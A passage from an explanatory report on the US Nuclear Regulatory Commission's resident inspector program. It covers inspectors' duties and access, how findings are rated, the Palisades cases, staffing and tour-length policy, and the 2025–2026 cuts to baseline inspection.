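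| Writing up inspections and enforcement | 25.5 | 16.0 |
| Supporting inspection and management | 12.5 | 19.2 |
| Miscellaneous | 22.6 | 7.6 |
| Travel | 10.5 | 3.8 |

Residents thus spent 53.4 percent of their time inspecting, close to the NRC's target of 56 percent. Regional inspectors spent 28.8 percent, a little more than the NRC's usual estimate. Residents could also visit the plant at night or on weekends more easily than regional inspectors could. But they spent nearly a fifth of their time on supporting work, much of it answering requests from other NRC offices and phoning a supervisor almost every day.

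The figures come from the first few dozen residents, almost all experienced inspectors, so they are weak evidence about the newcomers who arrived after the accident. They also do not separate watching work, which was the point of the program, from reading records. Greher and colleagues reported that direct verification had increased substantially but gave no number, so one cannot check Volgenau's prediction of an eightfold rise.

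GAO's assessment was more negative, partly because it used the residents' own estimates. They told the NRC in a questionnaire that they spent 20 to 25 percent of their time on clerical work, and a few said as much as 60 percent. Some spent six to eight hours a week collecting the mail. The NRC would not have it delivered to the plant in case the utility tampered with it, so inspectors had to drive every day to a post office that might be 25 or 30 miles away. The NRC had only recently written job descriptions for part-time clerks who could take over some of this work.

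The auditors also found that the NRC had added residents without properly deciding what regional inspectors should stop doing. It had kept its hundreds of regional inspection procedures almost intact and written more for the residents. When one resident complained that the procedures for inspecting pipes duplicated each other, a supervisor left them unchanged and sent someone to help carry them out. Some regions instead told residents to complete the whole revised program by themselves, which Greher and colleagues say was extremely difficult.

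NRC officials generally agreed with GAO's criticisms. When the review came out, they were already rewriting the procedures to include more observation for all inspectors and separate instructions for the second residents. Each region would divide the work between its regional and resident inspectors. Officials hoped to have the new version ready early in 1980. The residents supported the idea of the program, but the eight whom Teknekron interviewed generally felt that they had so far put more into it than they had gotten out of it.

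## What does a resident inspector do, and what can one order?

A resident inspector can go almost anywhere in a plant, read its records and question its staff, but cannot order anyone there to do anything. Most of the job is noticing problems. When the resident tells the licensee about a problem, the licensee has to correct it. The NRC then decides whether the problem was serious enough to justify extra inspection or a penalty.

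### A day at the plant

The NRC expects a resident, or a qualified substitute, to be at the site every weekday, and allows gaps of no more than three working days in a row. The daily routine begins with what the agency calls plant status, which means finding out what the reactor is doing, what has broken and what work the licensee has planned. *Plant Status* (2026), the NRC instructions in force since July, budgets 754 hours a year for this at a site with one reactor, 804 at a site with two, and 1,114 at a site with three. At a one-reactor site that comes to about three hours each weekday, shared between two residents.

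In the control room, the resident looks for alarms that stay lit, equipment in an unexpected position and drifting readings. The resident also talks to the operators about the state of the plant, and several times a week reads their logs and checks them against the panels. The readings the NRC lists for residents to watch include the temperature of the pipe downstream of a relief valve, a warning sign that operators at Three Mile Island failed to act on.

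Residents also sit in on the licensee's meetings, such as the plan-of-the-day meeting or the handover between shifts, to learn which jobs are coming up and which carry the most risk. Then they tour the plant, concentrating on areas they have not entered during other inspections. They look for corrosion, leaks, loose anchor bolts, charred cables, signs of tampering, and scaffolding that could get in the way of safety equipment. They also watch for workers who seem too tired to work safely. Following an NRC field guide, they check that any pipe workers have opened is covered or plugged so that nothing falls in. Sometimes a resident follows an operator on rounds, which can reveal faults and makeshift fixes that nobody has written down.

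Residents also screen every entry in the licensee's corrective action program, the system in which plant staff log problems and track repairs. Critics of the old regional system complained about this kind of record review, but residents can now compare the logged problems with the ones they found themselves. If residents keep finding problems that the staff missed or thought too trivial to log, the program probably isn't working.

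Residents keep in touch with their regional managers by telephone and email, and refer matters outside their field to specialists. They might tell a regional radiation specialist about a radioactive leak, or send an engineer photographs of a corroded pipe. They also report a few things to headquarters, such as a leak of more than three gallons a day from the reactor's water into the separate water that makes steam for the turbine.

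Inspectors must also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site on nights, weekends or holidays, and the NRC tells them to avoid a predictable pattern. Hours worked by visiting inspectors count toward the 50. These periods make up roughly two thirds of the year, so the minimum covers less than 1 percent of them. That may be enough to stop the night shift from assuming that nobody will come, but it gives the NRC very little chance of having an inspector in the plant when an accident begins outside working hours.

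### The inspections themselves

When a question from the daily routine takes more than about half an hour, the resident switches to a formal inspection procedure. Most of these procedures belong to the baseline inspection program, the minimum set of inspections that every operating plant receives. The program is part of the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC has used since 2000 to inspect operating reactors and rate their performance.

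Under one baseline procedure, for example, a resident walks through a safety system to check that its valves and switches are in the right positions. Under another, the resident examines how the licensee tests and maintains important equipment. The NRC wants inspectors to rely mainly on watching the work and its results, and to use documents and interviews to confirm what they have seen. Inspectors may also depart from the procedures when they find something unexpected. The first residents complained that they lacked this freedom.

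Each procedure sets a minimum number of samples, such as tests or pieces of equipment to examine. Inspectors choose the samples that seem to matter most to safety instead of picking at random. The NRC reasons that if a licensee deals properly with its most important equipment, its processes are probably sound. This uses scarce hours sensibly, but licensees also know which equipment the NRC considers important and may take more care with it. The results also can't show how common a fault is in the rest of the plant.

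At the end of an inspection, the inspectors present their results to the licensee at an exit meeting. The NRC's rule for these meetings is "no surprises", so the licensee should already know about anything that comes up. The conclusions are preliminary, since NRC managers may still change them. If the licensee becomes too argumentative, the inspector can end the meeting and notify a manager.

The NRC publishes residents' assessments in quarterly reports, which give an incomplete picture of the job. Residents do not have to record their plant status work in the reports, and they generally leave out problems the agency considers minor.

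### Access

Residents could do little of this if the licensee could delay their entry. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires licensees to let the NRC inspect their premises, activities and records, and to give the resident a rent-free office. In the version FindLaw publishes, the NRC suggests an office of about 250 square feet and supplies the furniture and telephones. The licensee pays for heating, lighting and cleaning.

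Under the same regulation, the licensee must give residents "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of its regular employees. Residents must still identify themselves and follow the plant's security and radiation rules. GAO noted in 1979 that a resident could walk into the control room without an escort. The regulation also forbids plant staff to tell others at the plant that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

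Some rooms are too radioactive to enter while the reactor is running, so residents arrange to see them during a shutdown. If a room is still too dangerous then, they can look at the licensee's photographs or video instead. The NRC does not expect a licensee to open up every such area just for an inspection.

Inspectors' access to documents also creates a risk for licensees, because the public can use the Freedom of Information Act to request documents that the NRC has received. At the exit meeting, inspectors are supposed to confirm whether they have returned any proprietary material.

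### What happens after an inspector finds a problem

An inspector who finds a problem must first judge whether it is more than minor. The inspector reports minor problems to the licensee, which handles them through its corrective action program. The NRC does not keep its own count of minor problems, although inspectors may include them when they review the licensee's trends twice a year. This saves a lot of paperwork, but it means the NRC depends partly on the licensee's records to spot a pattern of small failures.

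If the problem is more than minor and the licensee's performance was at fault, it becomes a finding, and the NRC gives it a color. Green stands for very low safety significance, White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high. For most problems with reactor equipment, the NRC has traditionally based the color on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The boundary between Green and White is an increase of one in a million, between White and Yellow one in 100,000, and between Yellow and Red one in 10,000. The NRC uses separate methods for problems in areas such as radiation protection and security.

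The NRC then combines the colors with performance indicators, which are statistics that licensees report on matters such as unplanned changes in power. It uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide how to respond. A plant with nothing worse than Green receives only the baseline inspections. A White, Yellow or Red result generally brings supplemental inspections, in which the NRC looks for the causes of the problem and checks whether the licensee has fixed them. The NRC does more inspection as a plant's record worsens.

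A case from the Palisades plant in Michigan shows how this works for a less serious problem. Palisades closed in 2022, and its owner, Holtec, is preparing to restart it. In February and March 2026, three radiation specialists inspected the plant and reported the results in NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026). They found elevated levels of airborne radioactivity around two jobs, one in a pit that is part of the fuel-handling equipment and one on a heat exchanger that helps cool the reactor after shutdown. The NRC considered sending a special inspection team but decided it was unnecessary.

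The specialists concluded that the licensee had not followed its radiation protection program during work with high levels of alpha contamination, which is dangerous mainly when people inhale or swallow it. They also concluded that the licensee had not assessed the internal radiation dose of several people who had been in areas with contaminated air. Both failures broke NRC rules, and the NRC rated both Green.

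The NRC rated the failure to check how much radioactive material workers had taken in as green because the color reflects how much harm the NRC thinks a failure caused or could have caused, rather than how careless the licensee was. The NRC treated both violations as non-cited, which means it recorded them publicly and left the licensee to correct them, without a formal citation or a fine. The specialists finished inspecting on 20 March, discussed the results with the licensee on 12 August and issued their report on 31 August. The licensee then had 30 days to contest the violations or their significance.

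The resident inspectors oversaw the restart every day but did not write this report. Since the program began, the NRC has left radiation protection, among other subjects, to visiting specialists.

### Should an inspector stay silent, advise or order?

In 1979 GAO's auditors asked NRC officials what a resident in the control room should do during an accident after seeing that a safety valve is open when it should be closed. The resident might say nothing, advise the licensee that something is wrong, or order someone to act. Some officials said the resident should only observe, while others thought the resident should do more. The auditors also asked about a resident who sees something that will become a violation if nobody attends to it. The officials could not agree whether the resident should warn the licensee or wait and issue a citation. The NRC had no guidance on either question.

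The NRC's current manual requires an inspector who sees an unsafe work practice, or a violation that could lead to an unsafe situation, to tell the licensee immediately. The inspector may never let the problem continue in order to gather evidence, even if speaking up spoils the NRC's chance of taking enforcement action later. Intervening makes it harder to see how the plant runs on its own, but staying silent would risk people getting hurt for the sake of a better case.

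A resident therefore responds to the open valve by advising the plant's staff. Residents do not run plants, and nobody GAO contacted thought they should ever take control of one, because the licensee's employees were far better trained to operate it. The NRC can issue orders. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, it ordered the operators of every American commercial reactor to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling. But senior officials issue such orders, and a resident who thinks one is necessary has to persuade them.

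Giving advice is harder during an emergency. Under NRC's *Follow-up of Events and Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2025), inspectors should form their own view of the plant's condition while disturbing the licensee's response as little as possible. They should not interrupt the operators, and they have to judge how much to talk to them based on how serious, complicated and urgent the event is. A resident who sees the wrong valve open still has to speak up, but probably to the supervisor rather than the operator at the controls.

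This compromise seems reasonable, though it might fail in an accident like Three Mile Island, where someone new to the situation could have helped. But the resident could also be wrong, and an operator who closed the wrong valve on their advice could make the accident worse.

The resident's main job during an accident is to tell the rest of the NRC what has failed, what the operators have done and what equipment still works. Risk analysts use this information to estimate, sometimes within four to eight hours, how likely the event was to lead to core damage. Their estimate helps managers decide whether to send a team and how large it should be. If no inspector is immediately available at the plant, an officer at headquarters follows the event until regional staff can respond.

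The NRC also limits the advice inspectors can give in their routine work. They may tell a licensee whether its plans comply with the rules, and they may share observations too minor for a report if the licensee wants to hear them. But they should not help improve a draft procedure, explain how another company solved the same problem, or tell the licensee's managers what action the inspectors expect. They also may not recommend a contractor, except when there is an immediate danger and NRC managers approve. These limits may frustrate both the licensee and an inspector who knows how to fix a problem, but they make residents less likely to end up inspecting their own ideas.

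A resident inspector cannot hold a licensee to a spoken promise, because the NRC does not treat what the licensee's managers say as a commitment until the company puts it in writing.

### Workers who report safety concerns

Residents depend partly on plant workers for information, because even two inspectors can see only a small part of what goes on. According to the NRC, residents ask employees about any safety concerns as part of their daily work. Workers can raise a concern with a supervisor, enter it in the corrective action program or go to the employee concerns program, a separate channel that the licensee runs. They can also take it to the NRC, through the resident or directly, and anonymously if they wish. The NRC calls a concern brought to it an allegation.

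A worker may not want colleagues to know about a conversation with the inspector, so the NRC's regulation on access requires the resident's office to give the inspector "both visual and acoustic privacy". Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids licensees and their contractors to fire or otherwise punish workers for raising safety concerns with their employer or the government. The NRC can fine a licensee that does so, but a worker who wants the job back or lost wages has to complain to the Department of Labor.

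NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* counts allegations from current and former workers, contractors and anonymous sources at each site. Most operating plants have only a few a year. Palisades had one in 2022, one in 2023, three in 2024, eight in 2025 and 12 in the first nine months of 2026. No other operating site had more than seven in those nine months.

A high number of allegations could mean that a plant is unsafe, that workers do not trust their managers, that they do trust the NRC, or that a lot of work is going on. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia drew 29 allegations in 2022, before either had entered commercial service, and only four in 2025. The amount of work involved in restarting Palisades may also explain part of the rise there. A low number can be just as ambiguous, because workers who fear retaliation may keep quiet.

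### The letter to Holtec

In July 2026 the NRC began an inspection at Palisades to find out whether workers were afraid to speak up. It sent the results to Holtec on 13 October in a letter with an attached report, NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026). The inspectors found that most of the staff felt free to raise safety concerns, but they saw signs that employees in the supply chain and quality assurance departments hesitated to use all the available channels because they feared retaliation. The NRC calls this a chilled work environment, and people in the industry generally call such a letter a chilling effect letter.

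The NRC also concluded that Palisades's managers already had enough information to see that something was wrong, including from the plant's corrective action and employee concerns programs. The steps they had taken in response had not worked.

The inspectors found no violations. The regulation forbids retaliation, but workers can fear retaliation whether or not it has happened. The NRC therefore made requests instead of issuing a citation. It asked Holtec to tell its workforce about the letter and to have an independent organization assess how free employees felt to raise concerns. It also requested a plan for the assessment within 30 days and a meeting about two weeks after receiving the plan.

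The NRC remained confident that the problem would not affect the planned restart, citing other protections at the plant, including independent checks on work, supervision and cooperation between departments. This is only partly reassuring, since quality assurance exists to check other people's work, and a plant loses some of that protection when its quality assurance staff are afraid to speak. Combs (2026), in *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*, reported three days after the letter that the restart was going ahead. The NRC was also going to let Holtec retrieve a fuel assembly that had tipped over.

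It is unclear how much the Palisades residents had to do with the case. One of the three people on the inspection team, Anthony Smallwood, was a senior resident inspector, but the NRC did not say at which plant. The agency wrote that it had acted on information from its baseline inspections "and other avenues", which it did not identify. Residents carry out much of the baseline program, and the NRC encourages them to attend the panels at which licensees review their own safety culture, so those at Palisades may well have noticed early signs of trouble. But the NRC did not credit them with doing so, and the growing number of allegations could have prompted the inspection without them.

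## Who is hired for the job, and how many does each site get?

The NRC looks for residents who already know something about reactors. Some come from the Navy's nuclear program or the nuclear industry, and others come straight from college, usually with a degree in engineering or science. Early on, the NRC had a supply of experienced inspectors to choose from, but its *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997) reports that recent job announcements had attracted essentially no applicants from inside the agency. The NRC was often filling the posts with people who had never worked there.

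Senior residents have usually been resident inspectors for some time. In November 1997, the average senior had worked at the NRC for almost ten years and had been a resident for nearly seven, compared with less than three years as a resident for the average junior.

Until September 2025, the NRC drew its applicants from engineering. That month the commissioners told the staff to consider people from the physical sciences too, and to accept relevant experience, however old, in place of some or all of the required education (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2025). They kept the existing training and qualification program, so the new applicants still have to pass the same tests.

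### Learning the job

Trainees take classroom courses, practice on control room simulators and learn the rest on the job. They then go before an Inspector Qualification Board, a panel of at least three people who judge how well a candidate would handle situations likely to come up at a plant. After qualifying, residents take refresher training every three years in the type of reactor at their site.

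By 1997 the NRC had too many vacancies to wait the 18 to 24 months that training had taken around 1980. Recruits in its development program often went to a plant within six months of joining the agency and finished qualifying while they worked there as residents. This is less worrying when an experienced senior resident can supervise the newcomer, but the senior then spends time teaching instead of inspecting.

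The NRC has also had trouble tracking which staff are qualified for which work. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, recommended that the agency better track and monitor its qualification programs. Earlier reviews by the same office had found staff doing work without the specific qualifications it required. These reviews covered the whole agency, so they do not show that any resident was unqualified.

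### Filling the posts

A resident has to live near the plant, which may be hundreds of miles from the nearest NRC office, and has to move again when the tour of duty ends. The NRC has tried to compensate residents financially. In 1981 it introduced a special pay scale for them, three steps above the ordinary federal one (a step is a small raise within a pay grade). It also asked Congress, unsuccessfully, to let it cover more of their moving costs, and estimated in 1983 that a resident lost about $7,700 on an average move. From 1994 it considered bonuses of 10 to 25 percent of salary for people entering, leaving or moving within the program, provided they agreed to go wherever the agency needed them.

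The NRC still lost 19 residents, or 11 percent, in fiscal year 1994 and 39, or 22 percent, in fiscal year 1997. Of the 109 who left from fiscal year 1994 through 1997, 72 took other jobs at the NRC, so the agency kept most of their experience even though the plants lost it. Meanwhile, the development program for new residents had produced two classes totaling 22 people, and the NRC was about to halve the program's staffing.

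Hiring remains slow. The NRC took an average of 148 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2023, against a federal benchmark of 80 days, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) warned that the agency risked losing applicants to other job offers. In June 2025, NRC officials expected the agency to lose about 10.8 percent of its staff that fiscal year, more than in previous years. The agency was under a hiring freeze at the time but was still advertising jobs in a few areas, including resident inspection. An NRC list from the same year shows six senior residents from the southeastern region on leave under the government's deferred resignation program, which paid federal employees for a time after they agreed to quit.

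*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the compulsory moves. In September 2025, the commissioners lengthened the tour of duty and told the staff to let residents work from home full time for up to three years after a tour, so that fewer would have to move when it ended.

Seven resident offices fell below 90 percent staffing in 2025, an improvement on previous years, according to the NRC's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026). If the NRC averages staffing over the year, an office with two posts falls below 90 percent when one of them is empty for 11 weeks.

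### What residents think of their support

Residents work far from the people who are supposed to help them. In March 2013, auditors invited 144 residents to answer questions for the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Survey of NRC's Support Provided to Resident Inspectors* (2014), and 79 (55 percent) did. Those who didn't reply may have been more or less happy than those who did.

Most respondents had few complaints about the job itself. In the results Lochbaum published, 88 percent thought the NRC did not take them away from their sites for too long, and 79 percent were satisfied with their continuing training. They were less satisfied with the help they got from the rest of the agency. Only 51 percent agreed that they received timely, high-quality technical help with regulatory questions. On whether they could easily find the right person to ask at headquarters, 53 percent said they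 could, 20 percent said they could not, and the rest took no clear position.

Their written comments resemble the 1979 complaints about clerical work. One resident wanted the office assistant to work more than ten hours a week, and another had not had a computer upgrade in at least five years. The auditors still concluded that residents generally had enough support to do their jobs. They recommended that the NRC give residents a formal way to raise such problems, and *Supporting the Nuclear Front Line* (Lochbaum, 2015) reported that the NRC had begun to do so.

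Nineteen percent of respondents, about 15 people, felt that the NRC did not properly consider residents' expertise and background when assigning them to sites. Lochbaum had seen this happen while teaching at the NRC's training center. He taught boiling water reactor technology, in which water turns to steam inside the reactor and drives the turbine directly. Pressurized water reactors instead keep the water liquid under high pressure and use its heat to make steam in a separate circuit.

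One of Lochbaum's students had joined the NRC after 30 years in the industry working only on pressurized water reactors, and the agency planned to assign this person to boiling water reactors. Another, fresh out of college, did very well in the boiling water course while the center was also teaching one on pressurized water reactors. The NRC promptly sent that student to a pressurized water reactor. These anecdotes fit the survey, though two cases cannot show how common such mismatches were. An agency that is short of residents may also put filling a vacancy ahead of finding the best match.

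### How many at each site

The NRC has changed its rule for the number of residents several times:

| Policy | One-unit site | Two-unit site | Three-unit site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 plan | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1981 | at least 1 | at least 1 | at least 1 |
| 1988 ("N+1") | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2000 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The NRC could not afford to carry out the 1979 plan in full, so in 1981 it settled for at least one resident per site, which is why GAO later gave that as the minimum. The NRC still began to assign more than one resident to most sites.

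In 1988, worried about safety at some plants, the NRC decided that every site with multiple reactors should have one resident per reactor plus one more, which became known as the N+1 policy. The extra resident was meant to investigate problems particular to the plant while the others carried out the standard inspections, and also made it easier to cover for vacations and training.

The NRC soon began to make exceptions. From 1992 it could exempt a site for two years if the licensee had top ratings in at least three areas, including plant operations, and no poor ratings. It withdrew exemptions seven times between 1993 and 1999, so it had not abandoned the rule.

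By 1999 the staff wanted to drop the policy at all 34 sites with more than one unit. NRC's *N+1 Resident Inspector Staffing Policy* (1999) gives their reasons. Plants were running much better, with the average number of automatic emergency shutdowns per reactor falling from 5.28 in 1985 to 0.49 in 1998. The NRC had also cut its budget for extra inspections, and because N+1 protected the residents' posts, the regions had generally made the cuts among inspectors based in the regional offices. They were then borrowing residents from good plants to inspect worse ones. The staff thought it made more sense to base those people in a regional office and send them where the problems were.

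The staff wanted at least two residents at every site, including the 33 sites with one unit. A lone resident would need a substitute from the region during every vacation or training course, and would have no knowledgeable colleague at the plant to discuss problems with.

According to the NRC voting record, three commissioners approved the change, one wanted to wait for the results of a trial of the new Reactor Oversight Process, and one approved only part of the change because the case did not yet seem strong enough. NRC (2000) announced the new minimums that February and said regional managers could still assign more residents where necessary. The change returned the agency to the numbers it had planned in 1979, this time because it thought they were sufficient.

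The number of residents has fallen since the 1990s, when it was usually 170 to 175. The NRC had 148 residents at 67 nuclear facilities in October 2013 and about 150 residents in late 2022. The rule change probably explains part of the decline, and plant closures explain some of the rest.

### Inspection during the pandemic

In 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic limited inspectors' time at plants, and they did some of their work remotely. The number of Green findings, the least serious kind, reached a low that year. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) attributes the low to the pandemic's effect on inspections, and part of the rise over the next four years to the recovery from it.

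The staff also separate the problems that inspectors discovered from those that revealed themselves by affecting the plant. The problems inspectors discovered fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020, and rose more afterwards. It seems more likely that inspectors missed problems while they were away from the plants in 2020 than that the plants became safer, which would probably have reduced both groups by similar amounts. But the pandemic explains only some of the decline, which began in 2015, when the NRC gave inspectors new guidance on which problems were too minor to record. The figures also combine residents with visiting inspectors.

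The NRC's inspection manual now provides for changing the baseline program during a pandemic. The agency is also making some remote work permanent. It designed one of its new radiation protection inspections to be done entirely off-site, since the work is almost all reviewing documents and checking data. This seems reasonable for dose calculations, which can be checked without being at the plant, but the NRC created the resident program to move away from this kind of inspection.

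### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The latest changes began with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, in which Congress told the NRC to look for more efficient ways to inspect. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to "reduce unnecessary burdens". That July the NRC began telling inspectors to complete the minimum number of samples under each procedure. They had normally aimed for an average number.

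In February 2026 the staff proposed much larger cuts to the baseline program. These are their figures for annual inspection hours at a typical site:

| Area | Before | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem correction, event follow-up and performance indicators | 327 | 165 |
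| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The total falls by 38 percent, including the savings from July 2025. The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March 2026 with changes set out in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The staff had proposed replacing engineering inspections that averaged 280 hours a year with a single 175-hour inspection every year. The commissioners decided to hold it every three years, which comes to about 58 hours a year. That change alone would bring the total down to about 1,128 hours, a cut of 44 percent. They also kept a team inspection that the staff had wanted to drop, which adds some hours back. The NRC still announced a reduction of 38 percent.

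The number of residents per site does not change. The staff assumed from the start that every operating plant would keep at least two, because they valued daily observation and a quick response to events. This assumption covers only the large reactors now in use, and the NRC has not yet decided whether the next generation of reactors will need residents.

The cuts reduce the work of on-site inspectors but not their number, although officials told CNN's Nilsen that the cuts would not affect them (*Trump has undermined the agency*). Residents' procedures will take a net 232 fewer hours a year at each site. The NRC is folding separate inspections of flood protection, heat exchangers, maintenance and plant modifications into other procedures, and residents will examine fewer areas for fire hazards.

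The staff planned to give residents other work instead. Residents would spend 40 to 80 hours a year on the new engineering inspection and about 60 on subjects such as security and emergency preparedness. That would leave roughly 90 to 130 hours for helping with extra inspections and covering for absent colleagues. Residents may have more time to spare because the engineering inspection now happens only every three years.

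Residents will therefore do some of the work that visiting specialists used to do. The commissioners ordered training for this and also told the staff to prepare regional inspectors to help license new reactors. In 1980 the NRC had assured Congress that residents did not need to be experts in everything because specialists would continue to visit. That assurance is weaker if there are fewer specialists and residents do part of the specialists' work.

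The NRC is reorganizing at the same time. The branches that recruit and manage residents now belong to the new national office. The NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* describes a scheduling team there that arranges and staffs inspections across the country. This could help a region that is short of a particular specialist. The staff expected the cuts to affect the number of regional inspectors, though the NRC said in 2025 that it did not anticipate layoffs from the reorganization.

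The NRC has led mock attacks on plants as part of its security inspections to test their guards, but Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that licensees would run all of these drills themselves by 2028, with the NRC watching.

### Are the cuts justified?

The staff argued that plants have improved much faster than inspection has shrunk. Since 2000, the annual number of accident precursors (events or faults that could have contributed to a serious accident) has fallen by about 60 percent. Emergency shutdowns have fallen by roughly half. The average annual number of findings more serious than Green has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than in the previous 15 years. Yet baseline inspection hours had fallen by only 7 percent, from 2,165 in 2000 to 2,012. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told employees that security, radiation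 protection and emergency preparedness took a lot of inspectors' time and produced few findings.

These are real improvements, and an agency should consider results when deciding how much to inspect. But inspection may be partly why plants improved, so cutting it could undo some of the progress. The staff acknowledged that they could not determine exactly how many hours the NRC needs. They also listed drawbacks of their plan, including that inspectors might miss hidden faults without large teams and might be slower to notice early signs of decline.

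*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* contains the most detailed criticisms, although Crowell voted for most of the plan. He called the staff's comparison of hours somewhat misleading because it left out a peak of nearly 2,400 hours between 2007 and 2012. The proposed program would cut hours by almost half from that peak. He also doubted that the NRC could move people between inspection and licensing after a short course, especially when so many experienced employees were leaving. He recalled that investigators of Three Mile Island had faulted the NRC for paying too much attention to licensing new plants and too little to those already running.

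Crowell also wanted to keep a yearly engineering inspection until the NRC had studied the effects of the new one, but the commissioners decided against it. They agreed with him on keeping the team that examines licensees' corrective action programs, though they made it smaller and had it visit every three years instead of every two. The staff had pointed out that inspectors made 972 findings in ten years under the procedure that includes this team's work. Only 12 of these were White, and the team had made none of the 12. Crowell replied that the team was meant to judge whether the licensee's whole system for fixing problems worked, and that this needed people from outside the site.

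His argument matters more because the NRC is also raising the threshold for recording a finding. Under the new rules, a problem generally must have had an actual effect to count as more than minor. A mistake that shuts down the reactor qualifies, but one that might make the reactor less reliable in future does not. The staff expect this to make inspectors' decisions more consistent, and licensees must still correct minor violations. But residents are most useful when they notice problems before they cause trouble, and the public will now see less of that work in inspection reports. The head of the NRC's Midwestern region declined to concur with the staff's paper, and the agency has not published the objection.

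Critics outside the NRC worry more about its independence. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair, told Nilsen that the United States no longer had an independent nuclear regulator, and pointed to the self-inspection that preceded the Fukushima accident. An NRC employee who spoke to Nilsen anonymously did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, but thought that inspectors would overlook more problems and that more inspectors would quit.

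The staff plan to finish reviewing the new program by December 2028, and the commissioners have said that the NRC can restore inspections if safety declines significantly. The reviewers will need to look beyond the number of findings, because fewer inspection hours and a higher threshold for findings would both reduce that number even if the plants were getting worse.

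## How long should an inspector stay at one plant?

Residents need time to learn a plant, but the longer they stay, the closer they may grow to the people who run it. The NRC tries to balance these concerns by limiting an inspector's tour of duty at one site. The limit was originally three years and is now ten.

American plants do not share a standard design, and each utility runs its plants differently, so a resident who moves has a lot to learn at the new site. Residents generally told GAO in 1983 that they had needed one to two years to feel comfortable at their current sites. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in isolated faults they had noticed early on, which led them to deeper problems. An inspector who had to leave after three years would have had little time to use this knowledge.

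The table shows how much of a full tour a resident would spend learning under each limit the NRC has used. The NRC had no fixed limit from 1984 to 1988.

| Limit | Years in force | Share of tour if learning takes one year | Share of tour if learning takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1978–1981 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 years | 1981–1984 and 1988–1998 | 20% | 40% |
| 7 years | 1998–2025 | 14% | 29% |
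| 10 years | since 2025 | 10% | 20% |

If learning takes two years, the first extension, from three-year to five-year tours, cut the share of a tour spent learning by 27 percentage points, while the next two extensions cut it by 11 and 9. The table also overstates the drawbacks of moving people, because residents inspect while they learn, and a newcomer may question things that everyone else has stopped noticing. A site with two residents can stagger their moves so that one of them always knows the plant.

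Many residents also leave long before they reach the limit. In November 1997, when the limit was five years, junior residents had been at their current sites for an average of 1.36 years and seniors for 2.13, according to the NRC. Both figures had fallen since 1994. If everyone had served a full five years, with starting dates spread evenly, the average would have been 2.5. The seniors' average was close to that, but juniors were quitting, transferring or being promoted well before five years, and the average junior was still learning the plant. A longer limit doesn't help a site keep residents who leave after two or three years, unless they leave because they expect the NRC to make them move later.

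### From three years to five

The NRC adopted the three-year limit because it feared, as Congress did, that residents would come to identify with the companies they inspected. Greher and colleagues wrote in 1980 that a loss of objectivity "appears more probable in longer assignments". They offered no evidence, but the program was less than two years old and little was available.

In 1981 the NRC extended the limit to five years. According to GAO, the NRC did so because keeping residents objective had not been a problem and because having two or more residents at many sites would reduce the risk of their losing objectivity. The NRC's 1997 history of the program attributes the change to high inflation and mortgage rates, which had made moving expensive, and to the agency's struggle to recruit and keep residents.

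The claim that objectivity had not been a problem was weak support for a longer tour. The first residents arrived in 1978, so by 1981 hardly any had been at a plant for more than three years. Their record could not show whether inspectors would stay objective in a fourth or fifth year. The extension also came just as the first residents were due to move.

### What a move cost the inspector

In March 1980 the NRC (1980) told a House subcommittee that moving to the plants had caused "severe personal financial problems" for some inspectors. Their old houses sold slowly, their new mortgages had higher interest rates, and they owed income tax on much of what the government reimbursed. The prospect of moving again after three years made matters worse. Greher and colleagues put the average loss at $5,000 and reported one as high as $14,000. Some inspectors also had a longer commute to the plant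 than they'd had to the regional office, and the government did not pay for the difference.

In December 1981 the NRC asked Congress to let it reimburse more of these costs, including mortgage fees, interest on bridge loans and title insurance. The Senate put the proposal in a bill, but negotiators from the two chambers took it out. In July 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, asked them to reconsider, if only for a two-year trial. He wrote that the NRC had not yet forced any inspector to move, and that regional managers feared losing residents to the industry when it did. He warned that without help the NRC might have to rethink its relocation policy, which could "seriously harm" the program's effectiveness and objectivity.

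Congress still refused, and told the NRC to study the problem. The General Services Administration and the Office of Management and Budget had both opposed the proposal because of its cost and because it would favor one small group of federal employees. The NRC expected its annual bill for moving residents to rise from about $600,000 to between $880,000 and $1.4 million. That increase was between 2 and 7 percent of the program's $11.4 million budget, which seems modest if moving inspectors was essential to keeping them objective.

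That study, delivered in April 1983, produced the NRC's estimate of $7,700 per move. The estimate was a forecast of losses, while the $5,000 figure described moves inspectors had already made, so the two do not measure quite the same thing. The government expanded its moving benefits in 1984, and from 1987 the NRC could use a relocation service that bought employees' houses. The bonuses the NRC introduced in 1994 and renewed in 1999 and 2004 were also meant to make up for the compulsory moves.

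### GAO's advice

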